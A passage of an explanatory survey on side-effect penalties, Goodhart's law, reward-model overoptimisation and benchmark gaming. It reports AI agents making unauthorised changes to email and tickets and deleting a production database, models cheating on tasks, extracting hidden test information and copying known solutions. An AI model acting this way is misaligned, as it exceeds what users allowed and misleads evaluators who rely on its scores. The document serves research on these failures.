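Relative reachability seems to fail here because of its baseline and because it ignores gains in ability. Turner and colleagues expect that it would also pass all five tests if it used their design choices. The agent that passed all five had a perfect model of its world, and a version without one failed the off-switch test.

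Surprisingly, random auxiliary goals worked. In the crate world, five were enough, and none had to resemble what the designers wanted. Turner and colleagues think they work because damage tends to interfere with many goals at once.

### Tests in SafeLife

Grid worlds like these have only dozens of states. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) is a harder test built on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. An agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. It also passes fragile green patterns that do not affect its reward, and its side-effect score measures how much it disturbs them.

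Agents trained without a penalty for side effects became 30 to 50 percent less destructive early in training, as they learned to focus on their task. Further gains in skill and efficiency didn't make them safer. A penalty based on the starting state helped somewhat in static levels but backfired where new cells kept appearing, because agents destroyed those cells to restore the original state.

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested AUP on four SafeLife tasks. They used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The table compares the AUP agent with one trained by the same method without a penalty.

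| Task | Side effects | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |
| Create patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects in every task and lowered reward in only one. A simple penalty for changing the starting state prevented more damage in two of the static tasks but earned less reward. AUP did worse with four or eight auxiliary goals than with one, which Turner and colleagues could not explain. When they set the penalty too high, the agent stopped moving.

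### Where the penalties fail

Doing nothing is not always a safe baseline. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a car on a motorway will probably crash if its driver does nothing. They also describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and must close it again to stop the wind from knocking over a vase. With the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalised for the broken vase when it opens the door and gets no credit for closing it.

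When small actions have large and unpredictable consequences, almost any action incurs a penalty. There may be no penalty weight low enough to let the agent act but high enough to prevent real damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses this by adjusting the weight during use to limit the long-run rate of bad outcomes.

A large effect is also not necessarily harmful. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a process that releases a little poison over one that releases a lot of oxygen. To prevent this, someone has to specify that poison is worse.

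AUP can include such judgements through its auxiliary goals, but designers have to choose suitable ones. If every auxiliary goal concerns the contents of an office's files, emailing a confidential file to a stranger incurs no penalty, because the agent can still edit every file as before. Random goals avoid a deliberate choice, but they still depend on how the designers describe the world's states. So AUP's measure of harm depends on goals. It replaces a list of possible harms with a set of goals, which may be easier to write, and treats losing the ability to achieve those goals as harm. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) rewards agents for remaining able to do later tasks, so it also needs a distribution of those tasks.

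### Side effects in current AI agents

Language model agents that use office software have many chances to do more than the user asked. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and recorded unauthorised changes separately from success. For example, a user asks an agent to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email, but two emails match, and the agent picks one without asking. The table shows five of the models.

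| Model | Goal achieved | Unauthorised change |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro tied for the lowest success rate of all 11 models and made the fewest unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 were almost equally successful, but DeepSeek made about three times as many unauthorised changes as GPT-5.4. Across all models, 12.8 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised change. Ambiguous requests inflate that figure because the scoring counts every run on them as successful. Without them, it falls to 4.1 percent. The models mostly overreached or guessed rather than taking resources from something unrewarded, so these results do not test Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's mechanism.

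*WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) is more optimistic. Across 24 models and 690 office tasks, the models that completed the most tasks generally did the least unintended damage. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7 percent of tasks and caused harmful side effects in 1.9 percent, while GPT-3.5-turbo completed 31.3 percent and caused harmful side effects in 38.7 percent.

This is partly a result of the scoring. A task counts as complete only if the final state of the databases is correct, so a run with a harmful side effect counts as a failure. Fable failed 2.3 percent of tasks, so it could not have had harmful side effects in more than that. Its failures were more often harmful than GPT-3.5-turbo's, at about 13 of 16 (roughly 80 percent) compared with 56 percent. The result still fits the council example, where a stronger system does better once the objective includes both services.

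Many training rewards are incomplete. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, edited correct runs to include an unrequested change and checked whether two benchmarks still accepted them. In one AppWorld task, an agent has to request money from three colleagues after a dinner. The benchmark also accepted a run that sent one of them a second request. Three published training methods use rewards from this task and would give both runs full reward, so training would neither encourage nor discourage the duplicate request. Adding a check on the number of requests solved the problem only for this side effect.

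As with the web benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues criticised, pass-or-fail scores here don't measure how bad a mistake is. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) notes that coding agents have deleted a production database.

Making the penalty for a violation larger may not help. *TAP* (2026) reports that with penalties four or eight times as large, most episodes in risky situations still ended in a violation, and the agent rarely checked before acting. The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at a task and rescales their rewards by how much they vary. If seven of eight attempts earn 1 and the other breaks a rule, that attempt's rescaled score is about −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 or 100. Training on penalties alone caused a different failure in *RLVP* (2026), where agents with no reward for finishing the task learned to avoid violations by doing nothing useful, and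 their success rate fell to zero in every run.

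## How proxy objectives fail under strong optimisation

An objective can cover everything that matters and still measure it badly. The council that rewards its system for hours spent on letters presumably wants residents to get helpful answers. Hours are a fair proxy for that while staff work as usual, but a system could earn the same reward by spending a whole day on one letter. If the council counted letters answered instead, the system could send everyone the same two lines.

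Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. According to Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020), the social scientist Donald Campbell had noticed the problem earlier and independently.

### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail.

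*Regressional Goodhart* happens because scores depend partly on luck, so someone who picks the highest scorer selects for luck as well as quality. Suppose agents' true quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10, and a test adds an independent random error with the same standard deviation. Both follow bell curves. The table shows the average result of testing some agents and picking the top scorer. In the last column, one agent in 1,000 gets a faulty score of 200, whatever its quality.

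| Agents tested | Top score | True quality of top scorer | True quality of best agent | True quality of top scorer, with faulty scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 10 | 71.8 | 60.9 | 65.4 | 60.8 |
| 100 | 85.5 | 67.7 | 75.1 | 66.0 |
| 1,000 | 95.8 | 72.9 | 82.4 | 58.4 |
| 10,000 | 104.5 | 77.2 | 88.5 | 50.0 |

Without faulty scores, the top scorer among 100 agents falls about 18 points short of its score. The shortfall follows from a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022):

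expected quality = average + (score − average) × quality variance / (quality variance + error variance).

This assumes that errors average zero. Here the two variances are equal, so half of the top scorer's lead over the average is luck.

A buyer who knows how noisy a test is can correct for this. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that this variant seems the easiest to beat. The correction can change a ranking. An agent that scores 80 on this test has an expected quality of 65, while one that scores 75 on a test with errors half as large has an expected quality of 70. But Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. Correcting a lucky agent's score doesn't reveal which agent is best.

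With ordinary errors, testing more agents still leads to a better choice, though not as good as the scores suggest. With rare but huge errors, shown in the last column, the buyer does best with about 100 agents. With 10,000, at least one faulty score is almost certain, and the buyer does no better than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the frequency of such extreme errors determines whether optimising a measure too strongly is useless or harmful.

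*Extremal Goodhart* happens when a relationship that holds in the usual range breaks down at the extremes. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

*Causal Goodhart* happens when someone changes the measure without changing what it stands for, or breaks the link between the two. For example, a teacher can alter students' grades without teaching them anything.

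*Adversarial Goodhart* involves other people or agents with their own goals. In a story that may not be true, British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

### Proxies that can never mislead

Some stand-ins might be safe however hard an agent optimises them. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *unhackable* if a change of policy that raises its expected value can never lower the expected value of the intended objective. A proxy is therefore hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

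J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′),

where J₁ is a policy's expected score on the proxy and J₂ its expected score on the intended objective. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may ignore some differences that matter.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer to have those two clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as, for each room, the robot either always cleans it or never does.

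This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten. It earns an average of 0.9 on the proxy and 1.9 on the owner's objective. Cleaning only the attic, every time, earns 1 on both. The proxy and the owner's objective now rank these two policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including those that act at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies in the same order as the intended objective, or if one of the two objectives gives every policy the same score. Their theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions.

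The proof is short for agents that can toss a weighted coin at the start and remember the result, because they can mix the best and worst policies in any proportion. Suppose some other policy scores the same on the proxy as following the best policy 60 percent of the time and the worst policy otherwise, but on the intended objective it only matches following the best policy 40 percent of the time. An even mixture of the best and worst policies then scores lower than this other policy on the proxy and higher on the intended objective, so the proxy is hackable. The proxy is unhackable only if every policy matches the same mixture on both objectives, in which case both objectives rank the policies identically.

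Two objectives either order all policies identically or rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, unless one of the objectives scores every policy the same. So a ranking for one purpose can't simply be a rougher version of the ranking for another. The theorem still applies when we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy.

The result is less of a problem for someone choosing from a short list. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies that do not all behave alike, some proxy differs from the intended objective but never ranks two policies in the opposite order. A buyer comparing ten finished models may therefore find that an exam never favours a model that does worse in a month of real work. Training is riskier because it can adjust a policy in tiny steps and reach policies that nobody has compared.

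The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if some policy neglects the dishes but solves climate change, although no robot learning to wash dishes will find that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a reference policy on which the proxy and the intended objective are correlated. The proxy is hackable only if the policy that scores best on it does worse than the reference policy on the intended objective. This comes closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether optimising the proxy would make things worse.

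### Overoptimising a reward model

Gao and colleagues measured how far an agent can optimise a proxy before the optimisation does harm. Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Checking the results against real human judgements would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of those labels to train smaller reward models as proxies.

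They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 family against the proxies in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, *best-of-n sampling*, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score at first rose and then fell as the proxy score kept climbing. These formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d).

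Here d, the square root of the KL divergence, measures how far the optimised model has moved from the original, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks when about 150 answers are generated and is a quarter lower at 22,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it still fit up to n = 60,000.

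Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Larger language models started out better and gained less from optimisation, but their gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same as for smaller models, and their gold scores peaked at about the same distance. So in this experiment, greater ability did not make overoptimisation worse. The noise in the first variant of Goodhart's law can't explain the fall in gold score by itself, because with ordinary errors the gold score should rise whenever the proxy score does.

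Later studies found similar curves in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested methods that train a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model, and found that the formula for reinforcement learning fitted their results too. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in a wide range of environments, optimising an imperfect proxy past a critical point often lowers true performance. But *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data.

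Optimising a proxy doesn't always improve true performance at first. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model trained on a proxy that rewarded surface features of its answers. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero, so the training was useless for the intended objective but not harmful.

Better reward models help only to some extent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, but by less each time. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on pairs of answers where one answer was written to exploit the model's weaknesses. On average, the models scored the genuine answer higher in 68 to 84 percent of pairs. When expressions of uncertainty had been removed from an answer, one model chose correctly only 21 percent of the time. A model with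 20 billion parameters did worse in most categories than one with 3 billion.

### Reward hacking in current models

*Reward hacking* means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, described many cases in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Its researchers first inspected runs with suspiciously high scores. They then read every run in the three affected groups of tasks and found many more attempts, which the first check had missed because most of them failed. Looking only at high scores therefore understates how often a model attempts reward hacking.

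Asking a model not to cheat has mixed results. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces a 2025 METR test in which the rate of cheating was 80 percent both with the original instructions and with "please do not cheat" added. The rate rose to 95 percent when the instructions asked for methods the designer had probably intended. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The strictest instructions lowered the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent, but stricter instructions made four models cheat more. Under the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating.

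Cheating can make it almost impossible to measure a model's ability. METR measures ability by a *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR (2026) found in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model it had tested with the same software. If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, the model's horizon is about 11 hours. If METR discards the runs with cheating, the horizon is 71 hours, and if cheating counts as success, it is over 270 hours. A model with a horizon of 20 hours would rank above GPT-5.6 Sol under the first rule and below it under the other two. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

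Reward hacking rates differ widely between models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found rates from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports newer figures, which the safety company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI reports that on difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

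*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining cheating rates from different tests, because the tests offer different opportunities to cheat and define cheating differently. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found many hacks on one task and none on a set of competition mathematics problems. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models on 21 games and found that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its behaviour in another. A ranking of models by honesty therefore also depends on the choice of tasks.

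A ranking by score would be least reliable at the top if more capable models hacked more, but the evidence that they do is mixed. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally hacked more, with exceptions for GPT models in one and Claude models in the other, and a third that found the opposite. Hacking is more clearly linked to problem difficulty. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), nearly every model tested tried to obtain answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems, which are also the ones that best separate the leading models.

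### Benchmarks as targets

A benchmark score is a proxy for ability. Developers compete on benchmarks and customers read the results, so ranking models by score can fail in the same ways as any other measure that people optimise for.

On the leaderboard Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, a model's score can be high partly because it was the luckiest of several. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the version they preferred. In simulations, testing ten versions raised the highest score by about 100 points. On the site's Elo-style scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 percent of comparisons. Some of this gain could come from finding a better version, but experiments on the site showed that companies can gain even from submitting identical models.

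Models may also have been trained on the answers. SWE-bench Verified is a popular set of programming tasks from public software projects. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce the original solution or exact details of the task's wording for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-Bench Pro.

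OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), after estimating that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken. Some tests rejected correct programs over details missing from the instructions, while others accepted incomplete programs. The best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. A model that passed every sound task and failed every broken one would score about 70 percent, so the top-scoring model probably passed some broken tasks.

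Even a sound task can measure the wrong thing if the model can look up the answer. Cursor, a company that makes programming software, had an AI model examine 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain, 2026) reports that in 63 percent of its successes, Opus had found the known solution instead of deriving one. When Cursor blocked access to the solutions, the score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. The score fell by much less than 63 percent, which suggests that Opus could have solved most of those tasks without looking up the solution.

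Blocking access changed the order of some models. The table gives Cursor's results on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual.

| Model | Ordinary conditions | Solutions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |

Opus 4.8 stays first, but the other three reverse order. Composer's lead over GPT-5.4 was tiny, but its fall from about 3 points ahead of Opus 4.6 to more than 4 behind is harder to dismiss. Cursor makes Composer, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this result.

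Whether looking up a solution is cheating depends on what the score is for. An employer whose programmer finds a working fix online has usually got what they wanted. The score is misleading only for someone who wants to know how the model will do on problems nobody has solved yet. Jain likewise advises evaluators to decide which behaviour they want to measure before deciding what a model may access.

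### Making rankings harder to game

Evaluators can keep their tests secret. OpenAI recommends privately written tasks because models are less likely to have seen them in training. But the public then has to trust whoever holds the test, and *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on private evaluators. Secrecy may also fail during testing, since METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol extracting information about hidden tests.

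Another response is to renew the tasks often. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a cybersecurity test from software flaws found in the previous three months, because it was concerned that older flaws might have affected the results. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes programming benchmarks that continually collect new problems, and others that repair old ones. In one repaired version of SWE-Bench Pro, blocking leaks turned 186 of a model's passes into failures and 15 failures into passes. But renewing tasks makes it harder to rank models over time. If last year's model was tested on different tasks from this year's, comparing their scores requires estimating how hard each set was, as capability indices try to do.

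Using several measures makes it easier to notice when one has failed. While the AI company Poolside was training a model, the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20 percent over a weekend to about 64 percent, enough for first place on the leaderboard. Adams, Patankar and Martin write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that they suspected reward hacking because other benchmarks showed no such jump, and they soon found the flaw.

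Averaging several measures also reduces the effect of luck. In the example with 100 agents and no faulty scores, averaging four tests with independent errors raises the top scorer's true quality from 67.7 to 72.4. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the tests have in common, such as a bias toward long answers. Manheim and Garrabrant note that using multiple measures leads to dynamics similar to those of a single measure.

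The remaining reply is to optimise less. Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must limit either the available policies or the amount of optimisation, and should check a trained policy before using it rather than trust its reward. Gao and colleagues found that penalising a model for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping early. But to know when to stop, developers need to measure performance on the intended objective at least occasionally, and they use a proxy because that is difficult.

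A buyer can follow the same advice by testing fewer agents more carefully. With 100 tests, trying 25 agents four times each leads to a true quality of about 67.6, almost the same as trying 100 agents once each. If one agent in 1,000 has a flaw that no test detects, trying 25 agents instead of 100 also cuts the chance of including one from 9.5 to 2.5 percent.
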